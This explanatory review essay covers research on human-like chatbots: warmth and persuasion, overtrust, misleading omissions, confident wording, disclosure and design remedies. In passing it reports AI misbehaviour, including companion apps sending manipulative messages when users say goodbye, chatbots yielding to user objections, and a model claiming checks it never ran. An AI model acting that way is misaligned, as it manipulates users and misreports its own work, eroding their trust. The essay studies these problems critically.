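In a larger experiment, the same three researchers found no sign that warmth increased reliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read that experts had recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier in an invented city. After they decided whether to approve it, an AI assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The warm version added praise and emojis, and some versions explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job or hobbies.

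The neutral assistant that made no personal references reduced confidence in the experts most. Warmth alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale and had no detectable effect on decisions. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people may have found the neutral assistant cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk.

All versions had a large apparent effect on decisions. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. But the task had no right answer, so the switches aren't evidence of overtrust. Every group also spoke to an AI assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same arguments would have been as persuasive in print.

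Other experiments suggest that the effect of humanlike wording depends on which human quality it conveys. Yazan and colleagues cite one in which people trusted an AI financial adviser more when it had an extroverted manner, although its advice was objectively worse. They also cite a study of an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less willing to trust its answers and less likely to agree with them.

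### Trading accuracy for conversation

Some users say they would accept errors for the sake of a human-like chatbot. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) surveyed 173 people in the United States about using ChatGPT and Google to find information. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used Google every day but ChatGPT less often. Participants rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5.

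| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.52 | 2.72 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier to use, despite incorrect or misleading information | 3.54 | 2.38 |

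People who used ChatGPT daily found it more human-like, trusted it more and were more willing to accept errors. Yazan and colleagues present this as evidence of overtrust. But daily users were just as willing to accept errors in exchange for ease of use as for human-likeness, so their answers may reflect a general liking for ChatGPT. They may also trust it because it has served them well, or use it daily because they already trusted it.

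The survey didn't give participants any wrong answers to accept or reject. Someone who knowingly accepts a few mistakes in return for a pleasant search isn't necessarily overtrusting, and may check anything important. The statements are also hard to respond to, because each combines a preference, a reason for it and a drawback. A person who prefers ChatGPT but doesn't think it misleads them has no obvious way to say so.

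### Harms beyond wrong answers

In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) sorted the concerns in 22 works on the ethics of human-like chatbots into three kinds of risk: false beliefs about the system, influence through simulated feeling, and misplaced social roles. Only six of the works reported empirical studies, and the researchers did not assess the quality of the evidence. Their review is therefore better evidence of what worries ethicists than of how often the harms occur.

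Users with false beliefs about a chatbot may take it for an authority because it sounds like one. In a study that Yazan and colleagues describe, people who mainly used a chatbot to look things up were confident even when they were often wrong. Several thought it was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

A chatbot's simulated feelings may influence how people use their money or what they disclose. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people tended to donate more to charity when they found the chatbot asking them warmer. This is only a correlation, and generous people may also be more inclined to see a chatbot as warm. But a company could use the same warmth to sell insurance. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople, who make customers feel understood while working for someone else. Ferrario and colleagues add that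 users may disclose more to a chatbot that seems to care.

When users misplace social roles, they expect from a chatbot what they would expect from a friend, therapist or partner. Kadambi and colleagues cite reports from people in intimate relationships with AI systems, many of whom were distressed when the system's behaviour changed. A company can replace the model behind a companion chatbot without giving the explanation that a human partner would owe after a sudden change. Kadambi and colleagues also mention a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after developing an intense relationship with a chatbot. A single case can't establish what part the chatbot played. Still, an experiment that finds no average effect on trust after a few minutes of small talk is weak evidence about lonely or very young users over many months.

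Some works in the review argue that human-like chatbots can bring relief, make people more open to care, and help when no professional is available. Ferrario and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which human-like cues had a small positive effect on how people responded to chatbots, including how much they trusted them. In their view, whether human-like design is justified depends on the setting, whether the design makes clear what the system is, and whether users knowingly treat the conversation as make-believe.

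The view that users are engaging in make-believe answers some of these concerns well. A person can enjoy a chatbot's sympathy as they enjoy a character in a novel, without expecting anything from it later. It is a weaker answer to the worry that users will trust a chatbot's factual claims too much, because a user can treat its sympathy as pretence and still believe what it says about a drug dose. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, participants mostly denied that ChatGPT had feelings, and those who denied it were no more reluctant to take its advice than those who did not.

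### True answers that mislead

Even a plain, impersonal chatbot can mislead through implicature, because people assume that a cooperative speaker has mentioned what matters. In an example from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), a friend asks Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show was. Betsy answers only, "Alex sang a song," which implies that the performance was dull. If a user asks a chatbot what a hotel's breakfast is like and it replies, "The hotel serves breakfast from 7 to 10," the user may conclude that the food is poor, even though the chatbot may just have found no reviews.

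An omission can also be falsely reassuring, which is usually more dangerous. Suppose a user asks what to avoid while taking a certain medicine, and the chatbot correctly names alcohol and grapefruit juice. The user will probably infer that there is nothing else to worry about. How much the omission should reassure them depends on how often the chatbot leaves out a real danger:

P(danger | not mentioned) = P(danger) × P(omitted | danger) / [P(danger) × P(omitted | danger) + P(no danger)]

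Suppose there is a 20% chance that the medicine has another serious interaction. If a careful pharmacist would forget to mention it 2% of the time, then hearing of none from the pharmacist lowers that chance to 0.5%. If the chatbot would leave it out 30% of the time, an answer that mentions none lowers the chance only to 7%. A user who reads the chatbot's answer as if it came from the pharmacist will underestimate the risk by a factor of 14, even though everything in the answer is true.

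The percentages are invented, and the research on misleading omissions mostly concerns text other than chatbot replies. *RCMN* (2026) analysed misleading messages in influential public discourse and found that most relied on unsupported inference, exaggeration, omission, missing context or false attribution rather than outright fabrication. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that many AI models fail to notice misleading omissions in news previews, while models that reason at length tend to flag harmless omissions as misleading. A model that misses an omission in a headline may well miss one in its own reply, but neither study measured how often chatbots' answers mislead people in this way.

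Users may protect themselves by reading less into a chatbot's words, as some participants did when they took an AI companion's irony for a misunderstanding, but this protection is probably limited. A listener has to believe that the speaker meant something other than what it said to recognise irony, whereas a user can be reassured about a medicine just by believing that the chatbot would have known about and listed any dangers it didn't mention. Colombatto and colleagues' participants credited ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning much more readily than feelings, so they might accept this inference even if they doubted that ChatGPT could make a joke.

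### Long and confident answers

A long explanation from a person is some evidence that they know the subject, because most people find it hard to keep inventing details. A language model can easily add another paragraph, so the length of its answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is reliable.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people allow for this. Across their main experiments, 301 people saw questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. One set of experiments used the models' usual explanations. Another varied the length of the explanations and how certain their wording was.

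Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the usual explanations. They may have done so partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models therefore answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and participants who judged by their everyday experience of chatbots would have expected better. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, which the researchers varied separately.

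More recent evidence suggests that a long response can even be a sign of error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones in nearly all the reasoning models it examined. Hard questions probably explain some of this, since they take more working and lead to more mistakes. The responses also include working that a chatbot may not show, so the final answers users see may not be longer when they are wrong.

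Longer explanations aren't always more persuasive. In the flood-barrier experiment, explanations tailored to a participant's background were about 21 words longer than untailored ones, but less persuasive when the tone was neutral. The extra words were analogies and personal references that added no information about the budget. Steyvers and colleagues' participants may have responded to how much evidence an explanation seemed to contain rather than to its length. An experiment could test this by adding empty phrases to one copy of an answer and plausible but irrelevant facts to another.

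Confident wording creates a similar problem. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, argues that habits suited to human conversation can mislead users. A chatbot's confidence may reflect a tendency to stay consistent with its earlier statements, or to give way when the user objects, more than it reflects accuracy. A user who gets the same firm answer three times may therefore mistake repetition for confirmation, and one who objects until the chatbot agrees may still be wrong.

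### What a flat assertion implies

Under Grice's maxim of Quality, a person who says without hedging that a museum opened in 1911 implies that they have some grounds for the date. Someone guessing would normally say "I think" or "around 1910". Whether users can infer the same from a chatbot's statement depends on how it responds when it has no such grounds.

A chatbot that can't answer a question correctly may guess or reply "I don't know". Suppose two chatbots each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses 60% of the time and the second 5%. The first gives 24 wrong answers and the second 2, so about 71% of the first chatbot's answers are right, compared with 97% of the second's.

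These rates are invented, and real chatbots also differ in how much they know. A chatbot that knows more can guess more often and still make fewer mistakes overall. Rarely guessing also has a drawback, because a user may prefer an uncertain answer to no answer, as long as the chatbot says it is uncertain.

The same sentence about the museum can therefore be strong evidence from one chatbot and much weaker evidence from another, and users can't tell which from the wording. Discounting everything an AI says by the same amount doesn't solve this. In the example, a user who gave every flat answer an 85% chance of being right would trust the first chatbot too much and the second too little.

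## How designers can show users what the system understands

A chatbot that handles hints well gives users little idea of where its understanding stops. Designers can prepare people before they use the system, tell them that it is an AI, and write replies that show which question they answer. In one experiment, a few seconds of preparation made people more accepting of a faulty system, but it didn't help them do the task better. The law deals mainly with telling users that they are talking to an AI, but people who know that can still misjudge what it understands.

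### How the gap has changed since the first voice assistants

For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, mostly Apple's Siri, in late 2014 and early 2015. People often began with natural, indirect requests, such as asking whether to take an umbrella, and then dropped words until the assistant gave them the weather. The assistants seldom connected one request to the next. When one man heard today's forecast and then asked about tomorrow, the assistant offered to search the web for his question.

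Half of the users said they did not know what their assistant could do. Many gave up on a task after two to six failures and used the assistant only for simple jobs such as setting reminders. Users with less technical knowledge tended to expect more at first and to blame themselves when a request failed.

Jokes made the problem worse. All but one of the users had started by playing with the assistant, often looking for its scripted jokes. Luger and Sellen argue that these jokes suggested a social intelligence the system lacked. Users of Google Now, which had less personality, had more accurate expectations. But there were only five Google Now users, and they mostly used it for voice search, which is easier to understand than a general assistant.

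Current chatbots handle the umbrella question and the follow-up about tomorrow easily, so users rarely need to simplify their language. But users get less warning when something goes wrong. When Siri ran a web search instead of answering, users knew at once that it had not understood. A current chatbot that misses a hint usually gives a fluent answer to a slightly different question. Luger and Sellen recommended that assistants convey their abilities and limits without waiting for a visible failure, and that advice matters more now that failures are harder to see.

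### Setting expectations before use

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested ways to prepare people for an email assistant that highlights meeting requests. Some requests were indirect, such as "How about lunch? Maybe 1:30?" The researchers made the assistant right only half the time, because people in an earlier test had expected it to be right about 75% of the time. They tried three designs:

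- a gauge that stated the accuracy of 50%
- four example sentences, with the assistant's decision about each
- a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer

In the first study, 116 people saw one or more of these designs and then estimated how well the assistant worked. The average estimate was 68% among those who had seen the gauge and 79% among the others. The gauge lowered expectations, but they stayed well above the 50% accuracy it showed. The examples made people feel that they understood the assistant better, though nobody tested whether they did.

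In the second study, 325 people used the assistant to deal with 20 emails. One version missed eight requests and wrongly highlighted two other emails. People who had looked at a single design for about 15 seconds accepted this version more than people who had seen none (5.23 against 4.56 on a seven-point scale). The other version missed two requests and wrongly highlighted eight emails, and seeing a design beforehand made no clear difference to how people rated it.

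The benefit is uncertain because it appeared in only one version, where the comparison group had 23 people. The difference was not significant when both versions were combined. Preparation also did not make people faster or more accurate at the task, so the study shows greater acceptance rather than better judgement. The slider had the largest estimated effect, but it apparently changed nothing during the task, because the researchers had fixed each person's version in advance. A designer could use such a control to make people tolerate a bad system without improving it.

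People preferred the version that highlighted too much. They accepted it more (5.65 against 5.12) and thought it worked 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the version that missed requests, although both classified 10 of the 20 emails correctly. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that people can easily ignore a wrong highlight, whereas when a request is missed they have to read carefully and arrange the meeting by hand. The error counts also imply that people whose assistant missed more requests had more meetings to arrange, because their emails contained 13 real requests and the other group's contained 7.

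The result suggests that a chatbot's wrong guess about a hint does little harm if the user can see the guess and ignore it. A highlighted sentence is easier to see and ignore than an assumption hidden in an answer.

### Describing the system as a toddler or a professional

Designers also set expectations by comparing a system to a person, such as a butler or a friend. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) tested four such metaphors in a Wizard of Oz study. Participants were told that a travel chatbot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive, while a control group saw no metaphor. Everyone then planned a trip with the chatbot, which was really one of five customer-support workers who did not know which description the participant had read.

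The study had 140 participants. In a separate study, another 80 people read a description and, without using the system, said whether they would try it. The table compares the two metaphors that suggest low competence with the two that suggest high competence, on scales from 1 to 5.

| | Low competence (toddler, teenager) | High competence (professional, executive) |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in trying it | 1.50 | 2.95 |
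| Expected usability | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |

People who expected little liked the system more once they had used it, but few people wanted to try a system that sounded incompetent. Khadpe and colleagues explain the ratings after use with *contrast theory*, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. They write that people are less forgiving when a system described as competent makes mistakes. However, the high-competence group's usability ratings also rose after use, from 3.10 to 3.58, so on average the system exceeded their expectations too, though by less than it did for the others.

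A further study of five metaphors suggests that only an extreme description helps. Users' intention to keep using the system averaged 4.42 when it was described as a "toddler", a label few companies would want to give a system that offers travel advice. The average was between 3.35 and 3.55 for "young student", "recent graduate" and "trained professional", with no clear differences among those three.

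People who had read one of the warmer descriptions of the system (toddler or professional) were more willing to cooperate with it afterwards (4.23 against 3.85) and talked to it for about four minutes longer. The warmer descriptions did not clearly change whether people intended to keep using it.

The most popular description, "toddler", was also inaccurate. A human professional was doing the work, so "trained professional" was close to the truth. If the aim is for users to trust a system as much as it deserves, a metaphor that makes them underrate it fails, even if they enjoy the surprise. Khadpe and colleagues suggest attracting people with a competent image and then lowering expectations as soon as the conversation starts, for example by having the chatbot say it is still learning. This might keep more users, but the designer would be making a promise they plan to withdraw.

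A single metaphor also describes current chatbots poorly. A chatbot may draw on more pharmacology than most professionals know and still miss a hint that a child would catch. A list of its strengths and weaknesses would be more accurate, but fewer people would read it.

### Saying that it is an AI

The simplest disclosure is a notice at the start of a conversation. Freire and colleagues describe three stronger measures that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has discussed. A short introduction could explain how human-like cues affect people. The chatbot could regularly invite users to change its personality settings, as in a role-playing game, to remind them that somebody designed the personality. It could also break character occasionally to say that it is a chatbot.

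Disclosure corrects the belief that a person is typing, and it matters most where users might really hold that belief, as on social media or in a company's support chat. But Freire and colleagues describe several studies in which people who knew they were dealing with a machine still responded to it socially:

- In an experiment by Park and colleagues, language that expressed shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human-like when it openly identified itself as a chatbot. The same language had no such effect when the chatbot had a human name.
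- Students who spent a week learning to program Amazon's Alexa afterwards felt closer to it and thought it more intelligent. They did not find it significantly less human-like.
- Some users of Replika, an app that openly offers AI companions, wrote on Reddit that they felt obliged to look after their chatbot's needs, sometimes ahead of their own. Such posts show that this happens, but not how often.

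Disclosure also does little to prevent misplaced trust in a chatbot's factual claims. Participants in the population quiz described earlier often took ChatGPT's advice even though they knew its source. The label "AI" doesn't show users whether a chatbot will guess when it lacks an answer or tell them that it has none.

Customers may also trust a company less when they learn that its sales agent is artificial. Companies therefore have a reason to make the notice easy to miss, which is one argument for requiring the notice by law.

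Ferrario and colleagues found that ethicists often treat disclosure as a minimum and recommend further safeguards, such as a button for reaching a human professional in mental health chatbots and time limits for children in companion chatbots. But most of the methods in the review are proposals that nobody has yet validated.

### Stating the inferred intent

A chatbot can also show its understanding in its reply. Suppose a user writes, "I took my allergy tablet an hour ago and I've got to drive to the airport." The user hasn't asked a question but probably wants to know whether it is safe to drive.

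A chatbot that makes this inference without stating it might reply, "You should be fine to drive. It doesn't make most people drowsy." That answer is reasonable if the tablet was loratadine, a common modern antihistamine, but dangerous if it contained diphenhydramine, an older drug that often causes drowsiness.

A chatbot that states its inferences might reply, "Assuming you want to know whether you can drive, and that you took loratadine, you should be fine. It doesn't make most people drowsy." The advice is the same, but the user can now check both assumptions.

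The silent reply shows the user that the chatbot picked up the hint about driving, but its wording, "It doesn't make most people drowsy", falsely implies that the chatbot knows which tablet the user means. The user may conclude that the chatbot worked this out somehow, or that all allergy tablets are alike. The user learns from the other reply which question the chatbot answered and that it guessed the drug. Neither reply shows whether the chatbot is right about loratadine.

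Suppose 80 of every 100 people who send this message have taken a tablet like loratadine. A reply that assumes this without saying so misleads the other 20. If the reply states its assumption and three-quarters of those 20 notice the wrong name, only 5 are misled. The benefit depends on users knowing what they took, and someone who knows the tablet only by its brand name may not spot the mistake.

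A chatbot can state its assumptions so that users see what it inferred, whereas implicature-aware prompting is meant to help the model understand what the user wants. The preference for too many highlights over too few gives some indirect support for stating assumptions, because a stated assumption, like a highlight, is a guess that the user can reject. A direct test would give people the same advice with and without the assumptions behind it, base some of that advice on wrong assumptions, and count how many people act on the wrong advice in each case.

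Stating an inference gives the user more to read, which is unnecessary when the request is obvious. It can also be tactless, because people sometimes hint to avoid saying something directly. Someone who mentions finishing a bottle of wine most evenings may want to approach the subject slowly, and a reply that begins "Assuming you're worried that you drink too much" prevents them from doing so.

Stating an inference might also raise users' trust too much, since a chatbot can guess correctly what they meant and still get the medical facts wrong. An explanation can raise trust without describing what the system really did. In *Explaining the Wait*, an online study with 194 people, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) tested short texts that explained a chatbot's response speed. They called these texts "justifications" because the texts did not have to reflect how the system actually worked.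 The text increased trust and made the system seem more transparent when the chatbot replied instantly, but it had no clear effect when the delay depended on the length of the answer.

An assumption about the tablet is safer in this respect than a chatbot's account of how it reached its answer, because users can compare the assumption with what they know.

### Asking a clarifying question

The chatbot could instead ask, "Which tablet did you take?" Whether that is better than guessing depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. The expected cost of each option is roughly:

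- answering silently: (1 − p) × L
- stating the assumption: s + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L
- asking first: q

p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and d is the share of wrong guesses that users notice. s is the effort of reading the assumption, and q is the effort of answering a question. This simple version applies when users can correct an error they notice without further effort or loss, and when one question settles the matter.

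The table uses invented costs, with q = 1, s = 0.2 and d = 0.75. The lowest cost in each row is in bold.

| Message | p | L | Answer silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I need an umbrella?" | 0.99 | 2 | **0.02** | 0.21 | 1 |
| "We're hungry and it's our anniversary" | 0.80 | 2 | 0.40 | **0.30** | 1 |
| "I took my allergy tablet and I've got to drive" | 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 5.2 | **1** |

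The messages about the anniversary and the tablet are equally ambiguous, but the chatbot should ask for clarification only about the tablet, because misreading that message could cause a crash. A chatbot will therefore ask too often if it questions every ambiguous message, and will sometimes be dangerous if it never asks.

The calculation is reliable only if the chatbot estimates p accurately. If it is wrongly 99.9% sure that the tablet is loratadine, it will calculate the expected harm of a silent answer as 0.1 and give one. The tests with fixed questions in varied settings showed that models read too much into some situations, so designers may do better to make the chatbot ask a clarifying question on certain subjects, such as medicines, however confident it is.

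A chatbot's questions are more of a nuisance when the user is busy with something else. Luger and Sellen's users mainly wanted to use their assistants while cycling, driving or looking after children, and they considered it a failure when an assistant required their attention. Questions about something the user has already said are even worse, because they suggest that the chatbot has lost track of the conversation.

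A good question can inform the user before they answer it. "Which tablet did you take?" would be irrelevant if all allergy tablets were equally safe for drivers, so a cooperative reader can infer that they aren't. In case the user misses this, the chatbot could add, "Some of them make people drowsy."

### Repairing a misunderstanding

After a chatbot misunderstands, it can ask the user to rephrase, offer possible meanings or accept the user's correction. In the bank experiment described earlier, failures that the chatbot soon repaired reduced trust far less than those it never repaired, though much of the difference may come from whether people got their answer.

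A question such as "Do you want to apply for a loan or check an application?" shows the user which part of a request the chatbot has understood and which words might clarify the rest, whereas "Please rephrase that" alone doesn't explain what went wrong. The question also doesn't suggest that the user made a mistake, which matters because some of the less technical users in Luger and Sellen's study felt stupid when their requests failed.

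Khadpe and colleagues propose another way to avoid blame. Their chatbot would say that earlier users had meant different things by the same question, then ask for a rewording. This is polite, but honest only if the designers have records of those users. Saying "That could mean two things" would achieve much the same without needing any records.

When a user corrects one assumption, earlier advice may also need to change. If the user replies, "No, it was diphenhydramine," the chatbot should describe that drug and withdraw its statement that it is fine to drive. The reply "Diphenhydramine is an older antihistamine" would be true and relevant, but on its own it would leave the dangerous advice uncorrected.

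Repair works only if somebody notices the misunderstanding, however well the chatbot words it. In the bank experiment, the chatbot said that it had not understood. But a user who receives a confident answer based on the wrong tablet has no reason to correct it, so repair works best when the chatbot also states its assumptions.

### Expressing uncertainty

Freire and colleagues give an example of a warning an interface could show beside a doubtful answer: "Estimated confidence in this response is low. Independent verification is recommended." They add that a model's stated confidence is not calibrated, so answers labelled 80% certain may not be right 80% of the time.

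A warning helps only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and shows a warning on 20 of them. If it places the warnings at random, about 80% of the marked and unmarked answers alike will be right, so users gain nothing by checking the marked ones first. If only 8 of the 20 marked answers are right, then 72 of the other 80 are, and users can rely on the unmarked ones somewhat more. Even then, 8 wrong answers carry no warning, and users may check them less than they would if the chatbot gave no warnings at all.

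Some evidence suggests that wording can help. Besides varying the length of explanations, Steyvers and colleagues matched the certainty of the wording to the model's internal confidence. People then estimated the model's accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the study of an AI search engine mentioned earlier found that hedging can also make people less willing to agree with an answer, which is useful when the answer is wrong and harmful when it is right.

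When an answer depends on implied meaning, a general warning also fails to show which part is uncertain. A chatbot may be rightly confident that loratadine seldom causes drowsiness but not know whether the user took it. If it says only "I'm not certain", the user might look up loratadine, confirm the answer and still not check which tablet they took. Saying "I don't know which tablet you took" would show them what to check.

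### Spelling out what matters

Designers can also have a chatbot state important information that a person might leave the listener to infer. For example, it could write, "I opened 10 of the 40 files, and 3 were damaged. I haven't checked the other 30," instead of "Some of the files are damaged." The more detailed reply keeps the user from wrongly concluding that the remaining files are fine. In Grice's terms, it cancels the implicature.

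The same approach would improve the advice about driving. The chatbot could add, "If the tablet contains diphenhydramine, don't drive." A user who missed the assumption about loratadine might still notice this, and someone who doesn't recognise either name would learn that the ingredient matters and could check the packet.

A chatbot that lists things to avoid while taking a medicine can show that the list is incomplete by adding, "These are the two most common interactions, and there are others." "I checked your medicine against the three others you listed" is better still, because the user learns exactly what the chatbot checked. But a language model can produce that sentence without having checked anything. Designers could make it more dependable by having the software that performs the check, rather than the model, write the sentence.

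The case for explicit wording rests mostly on theory and on studies of related problems. Explicit replies are also longer, and longer explanations have made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate. If every answer ends with a standard disclaimer such as "This may not be complete", users can't use it to tell a thorough answer from a careless one, and regular users will stop reading it. So a chatbot should mention a limit when that limit could change what the user does. It should mention the 30 unopened files to someone who is about to delete the backups, but it needn't mention that it skipped the folder's icon.

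### What developers' guidelines and the law require

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets other companies give Claude a different name and personality, but Claude may not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. It also counts misleading implicature as deception, so a reply can be deceptive even if every sentence in it is true.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Models should also weigh the potential harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user. Such documents describe what developers want, and models don't always comply.

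According to Freire and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier acknowledged in its safety report on GPT-4o that natural-sounding voice conversation can increase anthropomorphism and emotional reliance.

Laws on chatbots concentrate on disclosure:

| Place | Main disclosure duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tell people that they are interacting with an AI, at the latest when the interaction begins, unless this is obvious | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
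| California | Give clear notice if a companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, with repeated reminders for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Tell users of AI companions that they are not talking to a human, at the start (at most once a day) and every three hours of continued use | In force since November 2025 |
| China | Tell users of human-like services that they are talking to an AI, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use | Draft rules published in December 2025 |

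The duty in the EU's AI Act covers chatbots in general, while the American laws in the table apply only to companion chatbots. People can disagree about which cases fall under the exception for obvious ones. Most people who open an app called ChatGPT know what it is, but a customer who types into a box marked "Chat with us" may not know what is replying.

These notices would not have helped the driver with the allergy tablet, who already knew that a machine was answering. They also do not stop a companion chatbot from exploiting a user's attachment. In an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, cited by Freire and colleagues, some companion apps sent manipulative messages when users tried to say goodbye. One app in the audit, Flourish, sent none, so companies can evidently build companion apps without such messages.
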